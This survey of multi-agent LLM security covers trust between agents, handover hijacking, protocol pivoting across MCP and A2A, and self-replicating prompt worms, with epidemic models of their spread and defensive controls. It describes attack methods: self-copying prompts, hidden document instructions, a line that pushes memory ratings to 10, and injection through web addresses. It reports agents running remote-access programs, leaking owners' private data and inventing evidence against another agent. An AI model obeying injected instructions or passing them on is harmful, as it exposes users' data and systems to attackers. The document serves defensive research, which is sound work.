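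Suppose that five honest agents start with a belief of 1 in a true statement, while an attacker always holds a belief of 0. Each honest agent gives a weight of 0.1 to its starting belief and divides the remaining 0.9 equally among its neighbours' beliefs. In a mesh, each honest agent has four honest neighbours and the attacker, so its belief b settles where b = 0.1 + 0.9 × (4/5) × b, which gives about 0.36. In a star with the attacker at the centre, the honest agents have no other neighbour and settle at 0.1. If the attacker is one of the outer agents instead, the honest agents settle at about 0.53 on average. Whether the mesh is safer than a star therefore depends on the attacker's position in the star. If the honest agents gave no weight to their starting beliefs, the attacker would eventually bring them all to 0 in all three cases.

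In this model, an honest agent that makes a single mistake, unlike a persistent attacker, returns to its starting belief as its neighbours correct it, and more honest neighbours make this easier. The same channels that let a persistent attacker reach everyone also let the group repair an isolated error. In *NetSafe*, the mesh did well on mathematics with one attacker, but its accuracy fell from 89 percent with no attackers to 44 percent with five.

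The studies also differ in what honest agents can check. In *MESA*'s customer-service task, one agent may hold the only copy of the order record, so redundant channels help only if they carry independent evidence. In *NetSafe*, every agent has the question and can recalculate a mathematics answer that looks wrong. Agents have no comparable way to check whether a factual statement is true, which may explain why the attacker did far more damage with factual statements than with mathematics.

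### Different attacks and different ways of deciding

Changing the task can reverse the ranking of topologies even within a single study. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested how systems respond when a user asks them to do something harmful. The danger in these tests is that dividing the work hides its purpose; no channel is corrupted. The table shows how often systems built on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

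| Task | Single agent | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser | 10.0% | 16.0% | 31.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 42.5% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| Operating a desktop computer | 4.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 13.6% |

The mesh has the most channels but was never the least safe architecture. Hagag and colleagues suggest that its agents see the whole request and can each refuse it, whereas a specialist in a star receives only an instruction such as which button to click. In the coding chain, a harmful request reaches the later agents looking like an ordinary design document. Some of the differences are small, such as the one-task gap between the chain and the mesh on the desktop test, which has only 44 harmful tasks. The mesh was also the least successful at harmless browser tasks, so some of its apparent safety there may be a lack of competence. The model mattered as much as the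 topology. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks under any architecture that divided the work among roles.

Concentrated connections can make errors worse even without an attacker. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied how false claims gain acceptance when six agents exchange answers over five rounds. Errors grew most in scale-free networks, where a few agents have most of the connections. Density itself, however, can help an attacker who wants information. The inference attack in *WebWeaver* was most accurate on complete graphs, where every agent is connected to every other.

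Studies that compare topologies may also vary how the system reaches its decision. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads among five agents, the dense networks decide by majority vote, while in the star, chain and ring one designated agent decides. If a dense network resists an attack under this design, the reason could be its extra channels or its voting rule. An experimenter would have to use the same decision rule in every topology to determine which.

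A system's exposure can depend heavily on its rule for acting on agents' proposals. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) tested a system in which several agents independently propose actions such as running a command. The probability of compromise was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven, when the system carried out any action that at least one of them proposed. Independent failures would produce almost the same result, since 1 − 0.76⁷ is about 0.85. If the seven agents failed independently and the system required four of them to agree, the probability would be about 0.06. Real agents often share a model and a weakness, so a majority rule is unlikely to provide that much protection. In the tested system, the risk rises because more agents can trigger an action, and it would rise even if they had no channels to one another.

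Jamshidi and colleagues also report an "attack surface entropy", a measure of how widely possible attack routes are spread across the system. It rose from 0.42 to 0.71 under prompt injection. Entropy improves on a plain count of channels in one respect, because it is low when one channel out of a hundred carries all the risk. But it doesn't measure the total amount of risk, so it can be high whether many channels are slightly dangerous or very dangerous.

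There is much less evidence on the effect of adding agents than on the effect of topology. In *NetSafe*, increasing the number of honest agents in the star from seven to nine reduced accuracy on facts from 74.9 to 71.1 percent, with one attacker in both cases. *AgentSafe* (2025), which proposes a defence based on controlling agents' access to data, varied the number of agents from four to ten, and the gap between its defended and undefended systems widened as the number grew. It tested chains, rings and trees as well as complete graphs, so the widening can't be attributed to channels growing with the square of the number of agents.

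## How trust between agents is abused

A false message does harm only if the receiving agent acts on it. Trust between agents means accepting a message without checking it independently. This definition is based only on the receiver's behavior, so it covers both a language model that follows another agent's instruction and a payment script that runs whatever the supervisor sends. Some trust is unavoidable, because if the supervisor looked up every order and read the refund rules itself, the shop would not need the database and policy agents.

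### Identity, competence, truthfulness and authority

When the supervisor accepts message 5, in which the policy agent approves an $80 refund, it relies on four assumptions. Each can be false even when the other three are true.

| Trust in | What the supervisor assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The policy agent sent the message | An attacker who controls the router forged it |
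| Competence | The policy agent applies the rules correctly | It misreads a rule about sale goods |
| Truthfulness | The message matches what the policy agent found | An attacker who controls the agent reports an approval where the rules forbid one |
| Authority | The policy agent may approve this refund | The shop reserves refunds above $50 for its staff |

Developers sometimes fail to check even the sender's identity. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, recently patched such a weakness in its MCP server. According to SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers*, the server checked that a session ID had the right format but not that it belonged to a valid credential. A caller without credentials could therefore make up a session ID and use the server's tools.

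The false delivery note exploits only trust in authority. Although the supervisor can be confident that the note contains the words "already approved", it has no reason to believe that anyone approved anything.

### Six grounds for trust

Whether one agent is mistaken to trust another depends on the basis for that trust. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases that protocols use.

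| Basis | What the receiver relies on | One strength | One weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, usually from a third party | A new agent can present them at first contact | They can lag behind the agent's actual behaviour |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | It needs almost no infrastructure | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of an action or state | The receiver need not know the agent's history | It is costly and only works for tasks with a checkable specification |
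| Stake | Money forfeited for misbehaviour | Cheating becomes expensive | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier dealings | It improves as experience accumulates | Colluding agents can fake it |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | It contains damage whatever the agent's aim | It can also block useful work |

In Hu and Rong's classification, an A2A Agent Card is a Claim. Signing the card protects its text from alteration, but an agent can still sign a list of skills it doesn't have. Attestation of running software is a Proof, although Hu and Rong also use "attestation" for the signed credentials they call Briefs.

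These bases support different kinds of trust. A Brief is good evidence of identity, and an injected prompt can't produce a valid third-party credential. Reputation is evidence of past competence and truthfulness, but an agent with an excellent record can still be compromised by a malicious web page. Hu and Rong describe Constraint as a substitute for trust, because it limits the harm an agent can do without giving any reason to believe the agent.

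Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They recommend requiring Proof and Stake before high-impact actions, using Briefs for identity and discovery, and adding Reputation as a supplement. They base their comparison on protocol designs, not experiments. The best combination depends on who owns the agents. A shop that runs all five agents itself gains little from Stake, since it would be fining itself. If it rents the policy agent from another company, that company could deposit $10,000 and lose part of it for each wrongful approval. The deposit would do little to deter wrongful approvals unless the shop audited enough approvals to find them.

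### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with special rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The term is older than language models, but it describes the attack on the refund service well. The supervisor is the deputy because it has the right to order payments, and the customer uses the delivery note to get it to order one. Nothing in the service checks whether the customer is entitled to $800.

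Changing the supervisor's credentials wouldn't help, because the customer never had them. An investigator reading the payment log would find a genuine supervisor using a permission the shop deliberately gave it.

A better authorization rule would depend on who started the request as well as who passed it on. Message 6 would then have to carry more than an amount and a card. A delegation token, a signed statement of what one party may do for another, could limit this request to $80 on order 4417. Software that reads the order record would have to set the limit, because if the supervisor's model set it, the delivery note could influence the limit as it influenced the payment. The shop can't refuse every payment that originated with a customer, because all refunds do.

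### Do models obey other agents more readily than users?

A model might refuse a harmful request from a user and carry out the same request from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful request was always to unpack and run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

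The researchers delivered the request in three ways. In the direct test, a user asked an agent with command-line access to run the program. In the document test, an innocent user asked an ordinary question, and the agent came across the instruction as invisible text in a document it retrieved. In the peer test, the agent that read the document had no command-line access, so it passed the command to a second agent that did.

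| Source of the request | Models that ran the program at least once |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Reports of the study often cite 82 percent for the peer test, but the figure in the current version of the paper is 100 percent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and comply with requests from them that they refuse from people.

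The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the 100 percent figure. Fifteen of the models ran the program in all three tests, so they showed no special deference to agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 did not run it when the instruction came from a document, but did when it came from the user. Only Llama 4 refused to run it for the user but ran it for another agent.

The scoring also doesn't show how often each model complied. Lupinacci and colleagues used six versions of the prompt, tried each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the program even once. A model that complied in 10 percent of independent attempts would have an 85 percent chance of running the program at least once in 18, so it would probably get the same mark as a model that complied every time.

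The peer test changed more than the sender. In the direct test, the command came with persuasive text, such as appeals to urgency, which may itself arouse suspicion. In the peer test, the second agent received the bare command, and its only job was to execute what the first agent sent and return the output. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they isolated trust between agents because each agent's internal structure stayed the same. A cleaner experiment would send the same bare command to the same executing agent, labelled once as a user's request and once as an agent's.

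The study is more informative about dividing work between agents, because its document and peer tests come close to the comparison Yang and colleagues ask for, with and without interaction between agents. Both tests began with the same kind of poisoned document. Moving command-line access to a separate agent protected none of the 15 models that had failed and exposed the three that had resisted. The separation failed even though the agent that read the document could no longer run anything, because the second agent ran whatever it received.

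Stricter instructions might have improved these results. Lupinacci and colleagues gave the agents minimal ones, such as a request to work efficiently and securely, because they wanted to measure the models' own resistance. The models are also more than a year old, so the percentages don't describe their successors.

### Hijacking the handovers

Prompt injection can also change which agent acts next. Triedman and colleagues (2025) discovered this attack, and the security company Trail of Bits built on their work in a set of demonstrations, *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*. Trail of Bits reports that Triedman and colleagues got several multi-agent systems to run arbitrary malicious code. The attacks worked across different topologies and kinds of content, even when individual agents had strong defences against prompt injection.

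They also worked when an agent explicitly recognised the text as unsafe. Lupinacci and colleagues saw something similar in their direct test, where five models identified the request as malicious and carried it out anyway. In a multi-agent system, an agent that recognises a danger may still pass the text on, and recognising it then helps only if the next agent receives a warning and acts on it.

Trail of Bits' basic demonstration has a coordinator, an agent that reads web pages and an agent that runs code. When a user asks for a summary of a page, the coordinator sends the web agent to read it. Text on the page leads the web agent to hand a task to the code agent, which then runs the attacker's program. The code agent is a confused deputy, because it has the right to run code and uses that right for the author of a web page.

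Other demonstrations exploit different grounds for trust. In one, the web agent uses a tool because its name suggests that it handles search results safely, and the tool inserts malicious instructions into its output. The name is what Hu and Rong call a Claim. In another, a web page makes the agent save a false user preference. When the user later asks for an unrelated page, the stored preference directs the agent to pass any code on that page to the code agent without asking. The preference appears to have the user's authority, though the user never wrote it.

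Trail of Bits also shows how a check in the wrong place can fail. In one version of the system, a model screens incoming web content for attacks. The attacker puts the instruction in the web address, which the user pastes into the request. The screening model never examines the address because the developer assumed that malicious text would only come from web pages.

These demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but they don't include success rates or a comparison with a single agent. They also show that limiting the web agent's permissions offers little protection if it can hand tasks to a more powerful agent that accepts them without validation.

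Trail of Bits suggests that software outside the language model validate the sequence of handovers before anything runs. Summarising a page doesn't require running code, so the software could block that handover whatever the agents write to one another. The refund service could have a similar rule that blocks any payment the policy agent hasn't approved during the same run. This would stop the $800 payment, because the attack skipped the policy check, but an attacker who controlled the policy agent could still satisfy the rule. Fixed rules also limit what agents can do for their users, because some people want an agent to follow the installation instructions on a web page.

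### Why trust is not transitive

Suppose the database agent gets its delivery dates from an agent run by the courier. The supervisor has good reason to trust the database agent about order records, and the database agent has good reason to trust the courier's agent about delivery dates. The supervisor still has no reason to trust the courier's agent about whether to pay a refund.

Hu and Rong describe trust as directional and specific to a context, so that one agent may trust another for one task but not for a different one. A statement about trust therefore needs three parts. Let T(A, B, x) mean that A has good grounds to trust B for task x. The example then begins with two true statements:

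- T(supervisor, database agent, order records)
- T(database agent, courier's agent, delivery dates)

Neither of them implies T(supervisor, courier's agent, refund decisions), because neither is about refund decisions. The mistake is easy to make in a system that doesn't record the task. If the configuration lists only which agents trust which, a chain of trust appears to connect the supervisor to the courier's agent, and text from the courier's agent can end up determining a payment.

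Trust can fail to carry over from one agent to the next even when the task stays the same. Suppose the supervisor accepts delivery dates from any source that is right at least 95 percent of the time. The courier's agent reports the correct date 95 percent of the time, and the database agent copies dates correctly 95 percent of the time. Each meets the supervisor's standard on its own, but if their errors are independent and never cancel out, the date that reaches the supervisor is correct only about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

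The agents may also have different evidence for a claim and different amounts at stake if it is wrong. The database agent might be able to compare the courier's dates with tracking data that the supervisor never sees. If it doesn't pass on the result, the supervisor has to rely on the database agent's word. A wrong date may be a minor nuisance in the database but can cost the shop $80 in a refund decision.

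The supervisor can reasonably rely on the courier's agent if it has grounds to trust the database agent to choose and check its sources. But the database agent's skill at reporting records is not evidence that it judges other agents well, so the supervisor needs separate grounds for this trust. The supervisor may not even know that the database agent made such a judgement, especially if that agent belongs to another company and answers over A2A.

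### Attacks that cross protocols

Trust can also go unexamined where one protocol hands over to another. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) lists implicit trust among the risks of MCP systems. In the same month, the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published a preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, about systems that use several agent protocols at once. He argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. In a protocol pivot, an attacker enters through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to gain abilities available only through another.

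The preprint describes three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who has gained influence through MCP gets more privileges through A2A, because the receiving agent implicitly trusts whoever delegates to it. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A and introduces capabilities on the MCP side. In the third, prompt injections are chained, so that text arriving through one protocol influences what an agent does through another.

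In June, Mohiuddin set out the steps of such an attack in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), where his name appears as Syed. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not an approved standard. In the draft, an injected instruction first enters content that an agent processes. The instruction causes the agent to call an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Such an attack is hard to notice, according to the news site Infobae, because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

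The flaws that organisations have fixed after Mohiuddin's reports are narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations fixed server-side request forgery flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. In this type of flaw, an agent gives the server an address, and the server sends a request to it without checking where it leads. An attacker who steers the agent can choose an address inside the organisation's network that the server can reach but the attacker can't reach from outside. The server is then a confused deputy, misusing the access that its position in the network gives it.

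Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives a severity of 8.0 out of 10 and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. Google supplied that score, and the entry includes none from NIST. The toolbox cleaned up its input but followed redirects without checking their destination, so an acceptable address could lead to a forbidden one. Google's fix lets operators allow or block ranges of network addresses. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server connects.

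JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content, but Mohiuddin says only one checked addresses against an approved list. He rates the flaw as medium severity, and JPMorgan confirmed it and deployed a fix. He also says five US federal MCP servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' claims. A flaw he reported to the security company Rapid7 scored only 2.7 out of 10, and Rapid7 fixed it in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

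The technical descriptions of these cases don't establish that one agent passed malicious instructions to another, although both iXBT and Infobae present them that way. According to NIST's entry for the Google flaw, an attacker could supply the harmful input directly or through a malicious prompt, and neither route needs a second agent. Such a flaw could serve as the second step of Mohiuddin's pivot, but fixing it wouldn't change how much a downstream agent trusts the agent that delegates to it. The Internet-Draft doesn't report a complete pivot in a working system. It tests its scanning tool only on servers built to contain the flaws and leaves validation on production systems for later work.

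Mohiuddin argued in May that the request-forgery problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five fixes support him, and so does SC Media's report that Pillar Security found the same type of flaw, with a severity of 9.1, in Grafana's MCP server. But a list of affected servers doesn't show how common the flaw is without the number of servers he examined and found sound. Request forgery is also a familiar weakness in web software that fetches addresses for its users, so finding it in MCP servers isn't evidence of a problem specific to agents.

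Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to iXBT. Studying the boundaries between protocols was not entirely new either. Two months before Mohiuddin's preprint appeared, *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) had examined weaknesses where systems translate between protocols.

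Vervier is right about how most of these attacks begin. The steps in the Internet-Draft start with an injected instruction, and an agent that ignored it would stop the rest of the attack. The new name still helps locate where the attacker gains authority. A developer who thinks only of prompt injection may focus on filtering what enters through MCP and leave the agent on the A2A side accepting any task from an internal sender. The objection fits the impersonation scenario least well, because a reliable check of the sender's identity would expose an attacker posing as a legitimate agent.

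## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

The false delivery note deceives the supervisor but spreads no further, because message 6 doesn't include it and the transaction agent therefore can't pass it on. A compromise spreads when an agent obeys an injected instruction and its output makes the next agent obey that instruction too.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can arrange this by adding a request to the note that the entire note be included in every outgoing message. A supervisor that obeyed would include the note in message 6, and a transaction agent that obeyed would include it in message 7. The supervisor would also include it in message 8, which goes to the customer-facing agent, the only agent that talks to all the other customers.

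Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built a self-replicating prompt from four parts: text that gets the agent to abandon its original task, a list of tasks for agents with different tools, a data field where each agent can add information for the next, and an instruction to reproduce the whole prompt. In their data theft example, the attack uses three agents, none of which could have stolen the data alone. The agent that reads web pages passes the prompt on, the database agent adds private records to the data field, and the coding agent writes a program that sends the records to the attacker.

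Malicious instructions spread only if each copy still works on the next agent, which is difficult because agents summarise and paraphrase what they receive. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active instances. It followed 30 chains of infection for each of three methods, up to five hops (steps from one agent to the next). When each agent had to retype the instructions, the chains averaged 3.0 hops, and the wording drifted from a "coordinator directive" to a "peer suggestion". A fixed web page or package doesn't deteriorate as agents refer others to it. Chains averaged 4.1 hops when agents passed on only the address of a web page that held the instructions, and 4.8 when they recommended a malicious skill, an add-on package that other agents could install.

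### The first demonstrations

Researchers demonstrated three such attacks in 2024. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named theirs Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. They targeted email assistants that automatically index incoming mail and retrieve relevant messages when drafting new ones. When an assistant retrieved an email containing a malicious prompt, it copied the prompt into the draft, so the prompt could spread to another user's assistant through ordinary correspondence. Zhang and colleagues object that the assistants were simplified and that the spread ended once the assistants stopped retrieving the poisoned mail.

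Agent Smith, by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, used an image instead of text. In a simulation, a single image could jailbreak one million multimodal LLM agents exponentially fast, getting them to ignore their safety training. Lee and Tiwari point out that the attack depends on agents that can retrieve images and does not use self-replicating text.

Lee and Tiwari compared their self-copying prompt with a simpler one that had the first agent repeat an instruction to the second, using chains of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler prompt rarely compromised more than two agents, while the self-copying prompt kept spreading down the chain. When all agents shared the full message history, copying mattered less because every agent could already see the attacker's text. For data theft, the simpler prompt did better in the longer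 chains, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task it could fail at.

One experiment simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The malicious prompt reached every agent in 4.7 turns in a town of ten and in about 11 turns in a town of 50. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so reaching all 50 takes at least six turns.

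### How memory revives an attack

Each agent in the town had its own separate memory store and retrieved three memories at a time, chosen for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10. It gave the infection prompt an average of 1.94, too low to compete with other memories, and the outbreak died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a sentence asking any model that rated the memory to give it a 10. GPT-4o did so every time, and the infection spread to the whole town. Each retrieval also reset the memory's recency, making another retrieval more likely.

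*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes the general pattern as three events in order. An agent writes text influenced by the attacker to a file or memory. Its software later loads that text into the model's input. The agent then does something risky, such as changing its configuration or messaging another agent. Any amount of harmless activity can separate these events.

Zha and Wang's attack used the task files that some agents check on a schedule. Once the attacker's text is in such a file, the next check puts it back into the model's input without any action by the attacker or the user. The agent may then post its output in a shared channel, where another agent reads it and writes it to its own task file. Their analysis tool found 31 places in three open-source frameworks where stored text could re-enter a model's input, and their attack crossed three hops between different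 frameworks. They conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because a poisoned file does nothing until an agent reads it.

Agents don't seem to remove malicious text from their own files. In *AgentWorm*, the text went into the configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. It was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials, and the agents carried out its instructions again after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the method of infection.

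### Recent experiments

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the most realistic test, on the company's internal platform. Each agent worked for a person and had been posting, trading and sending messages for weeks. The agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to look up its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent chosen from the directory.

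The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the agents' owners. The test shows that such a worm can work among agents with real histories, but six agents are too few to estimate how often it would work or whether it would have reached the rest of the platform.

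Microsoft Research also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in the network tests. The two settings used different attacks, so the contrast doesn't prove that the network caused the difference, but it is still a reason not to rely on a model's score from single-agent tests.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on five models, most of which developers have since replaced with newer versions. A trial counted as a success only if the victim agent saved the malicious text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials, with rates ranging from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks that used malicious skills succeeded most often, at 82 percent across the five models.

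*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested assistants that could not communicate directly with one another. Each served one person and had a private memory, but the people exchanged reports, code and other files. One of these files contained a prompt with instructions to remember an aim and to send every file the assistant later wrote to the attacker's server. The aims ranged from claiming that the user prefers Coca-Cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The server inserted a fresh copy of the prompt into each file and returned it, and the file could then infect the next reader's assistant.

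| Model | Assistants that adopted the aim, groups of 3–12 | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Assistants reached, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The larger groups had more time and started with three poisoned files instead of one, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the first. With the attacker's server, the assistants also don't have to reproduce the full prompt from memory. The researchers found that copies made from memory deteriorate with every hop.

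Better models made the attack more expensive to develop. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find a prompt that spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Grok 4.6, they stopped after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. They suspect they would have succeeded with a larger budget, since the results with Luna had looked similar at that stage.

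According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that prompt injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had also appeared during adversarial training of its models. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose a compromised agent writes to d others and each message compromises its receiver with probability p. The agent then compromises about R = dp others on average. In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone else is still susceptible. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) notes that this number must exceed 1 for an epidemic to spread.

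If R is below 1, each generation of compromised agents is smaller on average than the last. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until few uncompromised agents remain. An agent escapes only if every message it receives from a compromised agent fails to compromise it. If a share z of a large mesh ends up compromised, the probability of escape is about e^(−Rz), so z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

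The table applies these formulas with p = 0.02.

| System | Channels | R | Agents compromised, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, four partners each | 400 | 0.08 | About 1.09 on average |
| Mesh of 25 agents | 600 | 0.48 | About 1.9 on average |
| Mesh of 100 agents | 9,900 | 1.98 | About 79 if the outbreak takes hold |
| Mesh of 200 agents | 39,800 | 3.98 | About 196 if the outbreak takes hold |

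R in a mesh is (n − 1)p, so it grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the number of channels grows with the square of that number. The average damage does not closely follow either. An outbreak in the mesh of 100 takes hold about four times in five, so the average number of compromised agents is roughly 63. Growing the mesh from 25 to 100 agents multiplies the channels by 16.5 and the average damage by more than 30. The damage rises sharply because R crosses 1 at 51 agents. Far above that size, the damage can only grow about as fast as n, because almost every agent is already compromised.

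A limit of four partners works well here because p is so low. The success rates in *AgentWorm* were 0.40 to 0.84, which would give R = 1.6 to 3.4 with four partners. Even excluding the partner that passed on the infection, the lowest value is 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, still above 1. Those rates include up to three attempts on each victim, so they are high estimates for a single message.

Zhang and colleagues use the same formula to project how a compromise could spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They take the success rates from experiments, but they assume that each agent meets five peers per cycle and that all agents are equally connected. This gives R = 2.0 for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the least resistant. If operators clean 5 percent of infected agents in each cycle, about 95 percent remain infected in the long run, even with the most resistant model. If operators clean half of them,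 37 to 58 percent remain infected.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* estimated R by tracing who infected whom in the groups of 30. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and the figure fell below 1 as uninfected assistants became scarce.

### What the model leaves out

A single R does not show how much agents differ. In those same groups, 53 percent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. An extreme case is a star of 100 agents, in which the 99 outer agents can write only to the centre. With p = 0.02, a compromised centre infects 1.98 others on average, for a total of about 3 including itself. If an outer agent is compromised first, the expected total is about 1.06. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) accounts for such differences with a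 matrix of the infection that each node contributes to every other. The R of the whole network is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For the star it is 0.02 × √99, or about 0.2, which is below 1, so outbreaks die out even though the centre alone has an R of almost 2.

Agents also send more than one message to the same partner. If each message has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 26 percent. With four partners, R is then 1.05 instead of 0.08. Real attempts are not fully independent, so repetition helps the attacker less than this formula predicts. The *AgentWorm* attack compromised DeepSeek-V3.2 54 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78 percent within three, whereas independent attempts would have reached 90 percent.

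Peers can lower p during an outbreak. On Microsoft's platform, one agent responded to discussion of the attacks by writing a privacy manifesto, which became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had previously worked. Microsoft Research doesn't give a rate for this effect. Peers can also make matters worse. In another test, the researchers got one agent to falsely accuse another in a post and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of these agents invented further evidence, and an agent that called the post a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

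The assumption that messages succeed independently is most misleading when all agents run the same model. An average of p = 0.02 could mean that every message has a 2 percent chance, or that one prompt in fifty works on every agent. In the second case, a prompt that compromises the first agent is very likely to work on its neighbours, so R among four partners would be close to 4, although the average over all prompts is still 0.02. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model in each group, so its results include this effect. Using several models might limit the spread of some prompts, but it would also give an attacker more chances to find one vulnerable agent.

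### Which controls reduce spread

Controls can reduce the number of agents a compromised agent reaches, reduce the chance that each message works, or help people notice an outbreak.

| Effect | Controls |
|---|---|
| Lower d | Fewer partners, limits on messages and hops, fewer writers to shared stores, blocked outside servers, quarantine |
| Lower p | Training models to distrust peer instructions, labels on agents' messages, checks before text enters memory, locked configuration files |
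| Detect only | Message logs, tracing across agents, alerts for unusual traffic |

A hop limit stops a message after a fixed number of steps. In the mesh of 100 agents, a limit of three hops would hold the average outbreak to at most 1 + 1.98 + 1.98² + 1.98³, or about 15 agents. But the platform has to keep the count, because otherwise an agent could reset it by rewriting the message or saving it in a file. Limits on declared channels also fail if agents find other channels, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

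Detecting compromised agents reduces spread only if someone isolates them in time, which lowers d. Detection is also harder when agents rewrite what they pass on. Microsoft Research asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for another and report back. The agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire and obtained medical and other private details about the second agent's owner. A search for the attacker's original wording would have found nothing after the first hop. Microsoft Research recommends hop and rate limits, quarantine and tracing, but has not published measurements of how well they work.

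Lee and Tiwari measured a control that lowers p. They put the sending agent's name in front of its message so that the receiver could distinguish it from a user's request. This label alone reduced the success rate of attacks by only 5 percent. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76 percent succeeded after they adapted the infection prompt. Labels and marking together stopped all the attacks they tested, but they wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated prompts may get through.

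*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checked text entering an assistant's memory for instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory produced by the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The researchers had not optimised the attack to avoid the classifier, and the marking experiment showed how much less effective a defence can become once an attacker adapts to it.

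Blocking the harmful action does not necessarily stop the spread. Kimi-K2.5 saved the *AgentWorm* instructions in 65 percent of trials, ran the harmful command in 48 percent, and passed the worm on in 55 percent, so some agents spread the worm without running the command, its most visible symptom. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations they surveyed had effective controls switched on.

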